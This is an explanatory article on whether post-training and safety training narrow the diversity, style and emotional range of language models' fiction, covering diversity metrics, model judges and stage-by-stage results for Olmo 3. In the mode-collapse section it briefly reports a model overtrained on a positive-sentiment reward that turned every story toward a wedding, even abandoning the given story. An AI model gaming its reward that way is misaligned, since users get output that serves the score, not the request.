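# Does alignment training narrow the style, humour and emotional range of AI creative writing?

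## What would it mean for alignment to cost a model its style?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text before it. Developers first train it only to make these predictions, using an enormous body of writing, which gives them a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on post-trained, or tuned, models. Since about 2022, writers and researchers have complained that tuned models produce stories, poems and jokes that are flatter and more alike than a base model's.

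The broad version of this complaint is that post-training as a whole narrows a model's writing. The specific version blames safety training, the part of post-training that developers include to stop harmful output. Evidence for the broad version is not enough to support the specific one, since most post-training has other purposes.

### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text, and carries out a request only if doing so is a likely continuation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more writing assignments, one of them about a child whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. This was a reasonable prediction, because writing assignments often come in lists.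 InstructGPT, the version tuned to follow instructions, wrote a story about the frog.

OpenAI got from one to the other in three steps, and later pipelines mostly elaborate on them. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a single number r. They fitted it so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B comes out as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The last step was reinforcement learning. The model produced answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and training pushed up the average of

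r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y | x) is the probability of that answer under the model being trained, and π_SFT(y | x) is its probability under the model as it was after SFT. The second term penalizes drift from the SFT model, and β sets the weight of that penalty. A large β keeps the model's spread of answers roughly as it was, while a small β allows nearly all the probability to move to the highest-scoring answers.

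The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model and trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Both are forms of preference training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests.

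Developers mix safety training into the steps of this sequence instead of giving it a separate step, and they usually don't publish the mix. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives it for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose assistant went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. About 110,000 of the roughly 2.15 million prompts in the SFT mixture concern safety (5 percent), as do about 27,000 of the 260,000 in the DPO mixture (10 percent). The rest cover mathematics, code, science, general chat and other material.

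That small share is part of a training stage that has a large effect on safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0 percent of the time. The rate fell to 3.0 percent after SFT, then rose with DPO and was 3.9 percent at the end of training. The model therefore learns its assistant's manner and most of its caution from the same mixture of data. If the SFT model's prose is duller than the base model's, comparing the two cannot show which examples caused the change.

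### The alignment tax

The idea that alignment might make models worse is older than the worry about its effect on fiction. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called an AI aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless", and discussed the concern that alignment might impose a "tax", leaving aligned models weaker than raw ones. Their main test involved very little training. They put a prompt of some 4,600 words, made up of fourteen sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, in front of each task and measured how the scores changed. On Python programming problems, the small models did markedly worse with the prompt, while the two largest did better. On Lambada, a language-prediction test, the prompt lowered scores slightly, by an amount that did not depend much on model size.

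Ouyang and colleagues then found a tax from training itself. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original text-prediction training into the reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though the other three scores remained lower. The tax concerned the researchers because it gives people a reason to use the unaligned model.

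The alignment tax in these papers was a fall in scores on tasks with right answers, and it had little to do with safety. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, let the model comply with potentially harmful requests, and left training it to refuse for later work. In exchange for the lower scores, InstructGPT mostly gained the ability to follow instructions in the way its labelers liked.

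Ettinger and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of safety data separately. Working with the earlier OLMo 2, they added one kind of data at a time to a base mixture of 100,000 examples and tested the results on eight benchmarks, none of which tests fiction. Safety data lowered the average score from 29.0 to 27.0, the largest drop from any of the eight additions, and lowered a coding score from 23.2 to 14.0. Data on following precise instructions lowered the coding score almost as much, to 14.6, but raised the average.

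By 2026 researchers were using "alignment tax" to mean lost variety. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) tested the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 factual questions, asking each question ten times and grouping answers that shared enough word pairs. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average and the tuned model's into 3.58. This drop may not be a loss on factual questions, since ten people who know the answer should agree. Grouping by wording can also count ten paraphrases of one fact as ten different answers. The same drop would be a real loss in stories, because a request for a story has no right answer for the model to converge on.

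The literature on creative writing has adopted the idea in that form. *CreativeInstruct* (2026), a paper on training models for creative variety, treats a trade-off between alignment and diversity as a basic difficulty of creative generation. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) lists findings that aligned models vary less than their base counterparts, and concludes that making AI safe without making it homogeneous is an understudied problem. But those findings compare whole training pipelines, so a conclusion about safety needs further argument.

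### Four things a model could lose

"Flat" covers at least four complaints, and a model can earn any one of them without the others.

One possible meaning is a loss of across-output diversity, which is how much a model's responses to the same prompt differ. A model asked ten times for a story about a lighthouse may write about the same widowed keeper every time. A large loss of this kind after post-training is called diversity collapse, or mode collapse. Readers can't see it in a single story. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay page on the writer Gwern's website, argues that this is partly why the problem has lasted, since the default output looks better than before.

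Within-text variation is how much a single text changes from beginning to end. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for stories whose themes advance in even steps, whose strong emotions give way to neutral ones, and whose style becomes less varied. This is separate from variation between texts, since a model could write ten flat stories with different plots, or the same turbulent and surprising story every time.

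Alignment could also make a model unwilling to write some content. It might refuse to write a torture scene, or write one without the cruelty. This loss is the one most obviously connected to safety training, because refusing dangerous requests is part of what Askell and colleagues meant by "harmless". But a model could refuse every sex scene and still have a full range of voices for everything else.

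The remaining complaint is about literary quality, and base models are not an ideal standard for that. They wander, repeat themselves and, as with the frog, may not write the story. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. But they were judging a customer assistant on all kinds of requests, so their preferences are weak evidence about literary quality. Still, quality can improve while variety falls. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which AI help improved individual stories but made them less diverse as a group.

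An exchange from the InstructGPT paper shows how hard it is to sort a difference in voice into these categories. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 replied that eating socks gives a taste of enlightenment, whose true flavor is no flavor, which is in turn the flavor of smelly feet. InstructGPT answered that there is no clear answer but there are many theories, attributed some of them to experts, and closed by noting the lack of hard scientific evidence. GPT-3's answer is funnier. The researchers chose the prompt to show InstructGPT accepting a false premise, so it isn't a representative sample, but InstructGPT's answer also hedges. They had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, and they suspected that the model hedged in general because the reward model had picked this up. If so, the tone came from an instruction about honesty rather than from a safety rule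 or a theory of good prose.

### The mode-collapse posts of 2022

The early history of the subject includes a mistake about causes. In 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong, now titled *Mysteries of mode collapse*, popularized the phrase "mode collapse" for language models. Its writer, then at the AI company Conjecture, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with a tuned model, text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model gave nearly the same reply every time, saying that there is no one answer, often with more than 99 percent probability on each token. When the writer changed a sentence midway, the text usually returned to the same ending. When asked for a random whole number up to 100, the tuned model strongly favored 97, while davinci's choices were spread fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely.

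The post also describes an attempt to generate fiction. The writer wanted a greentext, a kind of clipped anecdote from the message board 4chan, narrated by a lawyer working for Google's chatbot LaMDA. In run after run, the lawyer left just as the story was getting started. Training on controversial questions might explain the stock reply about bugs, but it seems less likely that labelers had rewarded stories in which a lawyer leaves.

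The original title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* ended with the words "due to RLHF". *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, published on 19 November 2022, corrected this after several credible sources reported that text-davinci-002 never went through RLHF. OpenAI soon explained that it had instead used supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that labelers had rated seven out of seven. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account, and identifies the next model, davinci-003, as the one trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Before the correction, the post's writer had talked to dozens of people over several months about odd behavior "due to RLHF", and nobody had objected.

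The observations stood, but their cause was now uncertain, and RLHF could still have played a part. A commenter reported that Jan Leike, one of the leaders of OpenAI's alignment team, had told them the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their tendencies by imitation. The comparison also probably used the wrong base model, since the writer came to think that text-davinci-002 descended from code-davinci-002.

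Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's writing. The post relays an anecdote from Paul Christiano about an OpenAI model that colleagues had accidentally overtrained on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever story it was given to continue, it ended up at a wedding party, in at least one case by inserting a section break and starting an unrelated story. But that training rewarded cheerfulness, which is different from penalising harm.

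Models can still inherit style in the way the commenter suspected. Ettinger and colleagues replaced the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in Olmo 3's SFT data with answers from GPT-4.1, which is itself a tuned model. Any narrowness in GPT-4.1's prose could therefore enter Olmo 3 during SFT, which involves no preference training. To identify which part of post-training narrowed a model's style, a researcher needs the true base model, a checkpoint after each stage and knowledge of the training data. To attribute the narrowing to safety training, the researcher would also need a second run without the safety examples.

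### How much fiction people ask for

All this matters more because many people use chatbots for stories. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined 573,453 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. They used a language model to classify the conversations and checked its results against their own reading of 300. About 195,000 of the conversations, or 34 percent, involved a request for fiction, defined broadly to include roleplay, fanfiction and erotica.

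Two percent of the fiction users produced more than 80 percent of the fiction conversations. Counting only one conversation per user brings fiction's share down from 34 to 7.1 percent, which would still be a lot of stories. The chatbots were free and required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to test the limits on explicit material. The 34 percent figure therefore describes WildChat and shouldn't be read as an estimate for chatbot users at large.

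Which loss would trouble these users depends on what they wanted. Some 27 percent of the fiction conversations were sexually explicit, and for those users a refusal is a bigger loss than a cliché. Gupta and colleagues argue that predictability is not necessarily a fault in such genres, and that researchers who penalise it in stories written from one short generic prompt are testing something users seldom ask for. Other users sent nearly the same long prompt again and again, sometimes for months. One of them returned in more than thirty conversations to Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to undo her parents' forced marriage. Gupta and colleagues accept that some of this repetition comes from dissatisfaction with the last version, but think much of it comes from pleasure in seeing the same story come out differently. Users who enjoy that variety would be among the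 first to notice if the versions became too similar.

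## How is range in creative writing measured?

To measure across-output diversity, a researcher gives a model the same prompt several times and calculates how much the outputs differ. A set of stories can look varied on one measure and repetitive on another, because stories that share a plot may have no sentences in common, and stories with different plots may still sound as if the same person wrote them.

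### Differences in wording

The simplest measure is distinct-n. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

If ten stories all contain the phrase "the old lighthouse keeper", that four-word run adds ten to the total but only one to the number of different n-grams, so the score falls. Longer texts also score lower, because common words recur. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) uses a single-word version that corrects for length. This version divides the number of different words in a text by the average number expected if the text's C words were drawn at random from a vocabulary of V words, which is V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C].

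Self-BLEU compares the outputs with one another. BLEU is a score from machine translation that reflects how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. For k outputs y₁ to y_k,

Self-BLEU = (1/k) Σ BLEU(y_i, all the other outputs)

A high Self-BLEU means that the outputs share a lot of phrasing, so here a lower number means more diversity.

Neither score detects the same idea in different words well. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the opening of Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!", in which a lost man asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In 50 of GPT-4's 100 continuations, the policeman tells him to take the second left, and in 16 there is a bakery on the route. Counting words would pick up the bakery, but would be much less likely to pick up that the policeman helps in one continuation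 after another, since there are many ways to write that.

Word-level diversity scores can also improve when the writing gets worse. Random words and misspellings rarely repeat, so they raise distinct-n and lower Self-BLEU, and ten pages of gibberish would score as more diverse than ten good stories. Base models' output often goes off topic, so some of their advantage on these scores may come from errors.

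Researchers can also look for repeated sentence structures by replacing each word with its part of speech. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, did this with plot summaries and found that language models repeatedly wrote that a character's life "takes a turn when" something happens. Researchers can score such repetition by compressing the sequence of parts of speech with an ordinary file-compression program and dividing the original size by the compressed size. Repetitive structures compress more, so they give a higher ratio.

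### Differences in meaning

To get past wording, researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The most common diversity score built on it is the mean pairwise distance:

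D = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs

When stories are compared by their embeddings, a paraphrase adds little to the score. But an embedding of a whole story mostly reflects its topic, and Xu and colleagues argue that this is too coarse for fiction, where the novelty may be in the details of the plot. Li and colleagues warn that networks trained largely on web prose may exaggerate how far literary writing is from other writing.

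The Vendi Score uses the same similarities but gives a number that is easier to interpret. The researcher puts the similarities between n texts into an n-by-n table K, divides it by n, and finds the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_n of the result. These are numbers that add up to 1 and show how the set divides into independent directions of variation. As *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it,

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

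The formula for the Vendi Score comes from ecology, where researchers use the exponential of entropy to describe the diversity of species. If all the texts are the same, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no two texts have anything in common, the score is n, the number of texts. For values in between, *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a set with a score of v is as diverse as v completely dissimilar samples.

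Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, distinguish three properties that such scores can reflect. Variety is the number of kinds in a set, balance is how evenly the items are spread over those kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are from each other. They tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items, changing one property at a time and checking whether each score moved in the right direction. Several measures beat mean pairwise distance on all three properties, and Graph Entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network, did best overall. The real texts were about Wikipedia topics, so the ranking may differ for ten short stories.

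They also found that researchers use the names of these measures inconsistently. For example, "Remote-Clique" is the sum of the pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same formula.

### Counting kinds of story

Another approach is to sort the outputs into groups and count the groups. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, a test of how many different useful answers a model can give, treat two outputs as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. If c_i is the group that output i belongs to, then

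distinct_k = number of different groups among c₁, …, c_k

This measure counts two stories with the same plot but different character names as one. It is unrelated to distinct-n, despite the similar name. The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs of outputs themselves, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them, and found that it agreed with their labels on 79 of the other 100. They also tried BLEU and two similar scores, but these diverged from human judgment.

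A classifier that is wrong about one pair in five can distort the count. The procedure compares each new output with one randomly chosen member of each existing group and puts it in the first group that matches, so a single error can create an extra group or merge two. A bigger limitation for fiction is that Zhang and colleagues deliberately treat differences in style, tone and length as trivial. That makes sense for someone who wants several vacation ideas, but it means a comic and a tragic telling of the same plot could count as one story. Many critics of tuned models say this kind of range has gone missing.

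A count of groups also says nothing about balance. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues (2023) developed for detecting when a model is unsure of an answer, takes the sizes of the groups into account. If p_c is the share of outputs in group c,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Suppose a model writes ten stories, of which seven share one plot and the other three each have their own. The shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The large group contributes 0.25 to the entropy and each single story contributes 0.23, for a total of 0.94. The exponential of this total is the effective number of kinds, about 2.6. The set contains four kinds of story, but it is only as varied as a set of 2.6 equally common kinds because most of the stories are of the first kind.

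The table gives the other measures for the same ten stories, assuming stories within a group have a similarity of 1. Stories from different groups have a similarity of 0 in the first and last rows and 0.5 in the middle row.

| Ten stories | Groups | Entropy | Effective kinds | Vendi Score | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 1, 1, 1, unrelated plots | 4 | 0.94 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.53 |
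| 7, 1, 1, 1, half-similar plots | 4 | 0.94 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.27 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2, unrelated plots | 4 | 1.37 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.82 |

The number of groups is the same in every case. Entropy rises when the groups are more even in size, but it is the same whether the plots are half similar or have nothing in common. The Vendi Score and the mean pairwise distance change with both evenness and similarity.

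All these numbers also depend on how many stories the researcher collects. If a model writes a certain kind of story 5 percent of the time, a sample of ten stories will include none of that kind about 60 percent of the time. A low count can therefore mean that a model rarely writes something, even though it is able to.

### Measures made for stories

Li and colleagues designed measures for how a story develops from sentence to sentence. For theme, they embed every sentence and calculate the distance between each sentence and the one before it. They then divide the standard deviation of these jumps by their mean:

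unevenness = sd(jumps) / mean(jumps)

A story whose jumps are all the same size scores 0. A story that dwells on one thing for several sentences and then leaps to another scores higher, even if its average jump is no bigger. To check whether the score reflects the order of the sentences, the researchers shuffled each text 200 times and recalculated it. Human-written endings of *New Yorker* stories scored 0.104 in their original order, 0.023 higher than when shuffled, so the score does depend partly on sentence order. For the final tuned model, the difference was only 0.005.

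For emotion, a classifier gives each sentence one of 28 labels. The researchers combine some of these into families, such as "conflict", which covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. The score is the share of sentences in each family. GPT-5.5 produced the labels used to train and test the classifier, and these agreed reasonably well with human labels on 1,000 sentences (a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The classifier matched GPT-5.5's family labels 66 percent of the time and found only about half of the sentences expressing surprise or curiosity.

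Li and colleagues argue that these errors lead them to underestimate the gap between human and model text. In a simulation, a classifier with this error rate shrank a true gap of 20 percentage points to about 10. But the simulation assumes that the classifier makes the same mistakes on both kinds of text, and they measured its mistakes on literary prose. If it makes different mistakes on model text, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

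For style, they use embeddings from a network trained to respond to how a sentence is written and to disregard its content. They compare human sentences h with model sentences m using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(h, h′) + average k(m, m′) − 2 × average k(h, m)

The function k is close to 1 for two sentences in a similar style and close to 0 for two in very different styles. If the model's sentences are as similar to human sentences as the sentences within each group are to each other, the terms cancel and MMD is about 0. MMD measures how far a model's style is from human style, not how much the model's style varies. A model that wrote in every style might overlap with human writing and get a fairly low MMD. The researchers therefore also average the style embeddings within each story, calculate how much these averages vary from story to story, and divide by the same figure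 for human stories. A result below 1 means that the model's stories vary less in style than the human ones.

Other measures describe the shape of a whole plot. Tian and colleagues (2024) use turning points and arousal. Turning points are events that change a story's direction, such as a major setback or the climax, and their positions in the text show the pacing. Arousal is the intensity of an emotion, whether pleasant or not, and scoring it throughout the story gives a curve. Ten stories with setbacks in the same place and the same arousal curve have the same shape, even if one is about a heist and another about a divorce. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, use this approach to measure plot structure and emotional flow in longer texts. They use eleven diversity measures in all because they consider no single one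 sufficient, and they summarize the trade-off between diversity and quality with two more scores, Coverage and Dominance.

Some evidence suggests that measures of a story's shape detect losses that simpler scores miss. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that emotional arcs and types of opening still narrowed in models whose training was meant to preserve diversity. Researchers had judged such training by its effect on wording and embeddings.

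Xu and colleagues measure how predictable each piece of a plot is. They cut a story off at many points and have a model write K new continuations from each one. GPT-4 then checks whether a later segment i of the original story, or something like it, turns up in these continuations. If p_{i,j} is the share of continuations from cut-off point j in which it does, the segment's score is

S_i = −Σ λ^j log p_{i,j} / Σ λ^j, summed over the cut-off points before segment i

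The constant λ is less than 1, so early cut-off points count for more. If the model generates the same event from only the first few lines, the event is very predictable. The scores correlated moderately with how surprising human readers found the segments.

### Judging quality

Since bad writing can be very diverse, researchers also need a quality judge. NoveltyBench, for example, has a second score that combines quality with novelty and gives no credit for a repeated answer.

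The most direct method is to have readers rate texts without knowing where they came from. Tutone and colleagues had 115 people rate 200 short stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten other qualities. Half of the stories came from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum and half from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human stories averaged 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, which is not a reliable difference. However, 91 percent of the readers were native Italian speakers, and the stories were available in both Italian and English. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read one in Italian was rating a machine translation.

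Many people find it easier to choose between two stories than to score one. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into a ranking by giving each story a score. Ouyang and colleagues used its formula to fit their reward model, which in effect automates the comparison. LitBench, a benchmark for judges of creative writing, tests how often a judge picks the story with more upvotes from a pair posted on r/WritingPrompts. Creative Writing v3, a public leaderboard, ranks models by having a language model grade their stories and compare them in pairs. NoveltyBench takes its quality scores from a general-purpose reward model, which Zhang and colleagues converted to a scale of 1 to 10 using GPT-4's ratings of ordinary chatbot answers. A high score on NoveltyBench therefore means that the text is a good chatbot answer, but not necessarily good fiction.

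A judge trained on popular preference could penalize originality even if it predicts that preference perfectly. Suppose 35 of 100 readers prefer a strange story to a conventional one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the strange story scores 0.62 points lower, so anyone who always picks the higher-scoring story will always pick the conventional one. The scores are the same whether the 35 readers slightly preferred the strange story or loved it.

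Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, found signs that experts and the public want different things. They had GPT-5 mark the novel and the awkward expressions in pairs of passages, then tested whether these marks predicted which passage people preferred. Novel expressions predicted the choices of expert writers (an odds ratio of 1.88, where 1 means no relationship) and, less clearly, those of the public (1.24). The public was less likely to choose passages with expressions that GPT-5 considered awkward, but these had no detectable effect on the experts' choices. This fits the idea that the public dislikes odd phrasing that experts accept, but it's far from proof, because the experts were comparing human writers with models, while the public was comparing models with each other. GPT-5 was also poor at finding the expressions that writers considered awkward.

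The choice of training data may matter more than the use of a reward model. Saakyan and colleagues also tested reward models trained on AI passages paired with versions edited by expert writers. Passages that these models scored higher contained more expressions that professional writers judged creative.

Using a general language model as the judge brings other biases. Tutone and colleagues gave their 200 stories to Llama 3.3, again without saying who wrote them. It gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity, and the human stories an average of 4.90. None of the AI stories came from Llama, so this was not simply a bias toward its own work. Among the human stories, its scores for surprise were almost unrelated to the readers' scores (a rank correlation of 0.01). The researchers tested only one judge, but its behavior is a serious problem for studies of tuned models, because a judge biased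 toward the typical style of AI prose may score a loss of range as an improvement.

Lu and colleagues found that language-model judges were also inconsistent. When they ran the same judge three times on the same items, its verdicts matched only 40 percent of the time. In a test on problem-solving, asking whether a solution was unconventional instead of whether it was conventional reversed the verdict in about a fifth of cases.

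Their most striking result is that a judge was right about the creativity of plot summaries only 51 percent of the time, but this is weaker than it sounds. They counted a plot as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality, and only 3 of 300 plots passed. All 3 were by humans, and the judge gave human plots a higher average score (2.69) than machine plots (2.02). They had also labeled every human plot creative and every machine plot uncreative, so the test partly measured whether the judge could tell human plots from machine ones.

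### How well the scores match readers

Several researchers have tested whether unusual wording is a sign of creativity. Saakyan and colleagues asked 26 professional writers to read passages closely, half of them from *New Yorker* fiction and half from language models. The writers made 8,618 judgments of individual expressions. An expression counted as creative if it was novel, made sense by itself and made sense in context. The researchers then measured how rare its word sequences were in trillions of words of training text, using perplexity. For N tokens this is

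perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely ones.

Rarer expressions were more likely to be judged creative, with the odds nearly doubling for each standard deviation increase in log perplexity. About 91 percent of the judgments on the rarest quarter of expressions still did not rate them as creative, but a high figure is expected because the writers marked only about 7 percent of all expressions as novel. Individual examples show more clearly that rarity is an imperfect measure of creativity. A writer judged "Even when you're here, you're not here" creative, although it is made of very common word sequences. GPT-5's phrase about "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" is very rare, but it failed the test of making sense in context. Rarer expressions were more likely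 to fail that test in text from the open models, while rarity made no difference in human text.

The Creativity Index is a more elaborate score of the same type. It calculates the share of a text's words that don't belong to any sequence of at least L words found on the web, then adds or averages the results over a range of values of L. Lu and colleagues showed that the gap between human and machine writing depends on the range chosen. Human plots scored 0.65 and machine plots 0.47 when L was 5, but the scores were 0.92 and 0.87 when L ran from 5 to 11. In Saakyan and colleagues' study, the index predicted which passages experts preferred, but it added nothing useful once the researchers accounted for GPT-5's count of novel expressions.

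Tutone and colleagues compared their readers' ratings with seven automatic measures, and most of the correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. The correlation between the Creativity Index and readers' ratings of creativity was 0.07. Each story had only about two ratings on average, so disagreements between readers would hide part of any real relationship. Still, these results don't justify using any of the measures in place of readers.

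These studies examine whether a score can identify a creative text, which is a different task from measuring range. A distinct-n score can correctly show that ten stories use many different words even if none of them is good, so a high score isn't evidence of imagination.

People agree fairly well about which stories are alike. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) showed annotators a story and asked which of two others was closer to it in narrative. Two annotators gave the same answer for 86 of 100 sets, where guessing would give 50. Agreement between the annotators fell to 76 percent when the three stories came from three different language models. A method that summarizes each story's themes, events and outcome and then compares embeddings of the summaries matched the annotators' choices 82 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for GPT-5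 and 77 percent for a smaller model trained on Bradley-Terry comparisons. Automatic judges therefore seem more reliable at recognizing similar stories than at scoring creativity, though Li and colleagues' measures of theme, emotion and style have not yet had a comparable test with readers.

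## Do tuned models write with less range of style and emotion than base models?

Researchers measured this narrowing on ordinary tasks before anyone studied it in fiction. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) trained a small LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by RLHF. They used each version to generate 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF version's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT version's. Even its summaries of different posts were slightly more alike, which suggests that training had pushed the model toward one way of writing whatever the subject. Raising the penalty for drifting away from the SFT model should have preserved variety, but it reduced variety further. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity between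 SFT and RLHF models that follow general instructions, possibly because their measures suit short outputs. They also did not measure the diversity of a base model.

Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The chat version's 200 completions of "Grace Hopper was" fell into a few clusters, while the base version's were scattered. When Mohammadi steered a completion away from the chat model's usual answer, the model returned to it. The paper's subtitle presents this as a downside of "debiasing" language models. However, the chat version had been through all of Meta's post-training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of debiasing from that of the rest of the training.

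### A model at four stages of training

Li and colleagues are among the few who have studied fiction at each stage of training. They had four versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 (the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR) complete stories written by people. Most of the stories (3,023) came from *The New Yorker*, published between 1945 and 2019. Another 230 came from Tell Me a Story, a collection that 28 recruited writers produced in workshops from set prompts, and 100 came from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. The researchers cut each story off after 40, 60, 80 and 90 percent of its sentences, and each version wrote five endings from each point. They compared these endings with the author's own.

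The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*. The emotion rows show the percentage of sentences in each emotion family, leaving out a small residual family. Style variance is how much the endings differ in style from story to story, with the human endings set at 1.

| *New Yorker* endings | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
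| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Style variance | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Unevenness of theme falls until DPO and then stops falling. The final model's endings shift subject slightly more between neighboring sentences than the human ones do (an average distance of 1.167 against 1.133), but the shifts are more similar in size. Li and colleagues trace the human unevenness to deliberate breaks, such as an interruption or an unexplained jump in time.

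Post-training reduced unevenness in long endings but not in short ones, a difference the averages don't show. Given the first 40 percent of a story, the base model was about as uneven as the human authors (0.106 against 0.107), while the RLVR model scored 0.083. Given the first 90 percent, the base model scored 0.075, which was lower than the tuned models. The RLVR model scored 0.078 and the human endings 0.100.

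In one of the workshop stories, a painter wakes up after a room from a painting seemed to become real. In the human ending, he smells bacon and supposes that Paul is making breakfast. In the base model's ending, something is terribly wrong. In the RLVR model's, "He sat up slowly, joints creaking, but felt strangely refreshed." About half of the sentences in the human ending express conflict, surprise or curiosity, compared with 42 percent in the base model's and 17 percent in the RLVR model's. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the pattern, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

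### The base model is not human-like either

The base model's *New Yorker* endings were already emotionally lopsided, so the emotion results don't show a rich range being lost in tuning. Nearly half of the sentences in those endings expressed conflict, another third expressed surprise or curiosity, and almost none expressed sadness or warmth. SFT brought both back, and they stayed fairly stable afterwards, with sadness ending slightly above the human level.

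Whether post-training narrowed the emotional range therefore depends on whether range means variety or intensity. Entropy gives an effective number of emotions, as it does for kinds of story. Across the seven families (the six in the table and the residual one), the human endings contain the equivalent of about 6.0 equally common emotions, the base model's 3.6, the SFT model's 5.5 and the RLVR model's 5.2. By that count, the tuned models had a wider emotional range than the base model. But they lost intensity, because neutral sentences replaced anger and surprise.

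Part of the base model's excess may also come from its long sentences. Its *New Yorker* endings averaged 498 words in 12 sentences, or about 41 words per sentence, compared with about 16 in the human endings. The classifier gives each sentence a single label, and a longer sentence has more chances to contain something that isn't neutral. In the other two collections, where the base model's sentences were shorter, its share of conflict was close to the human share (12.2 percent against 11.2 for the workshop stories, and 9.7 against 9.9 for StoryStar).

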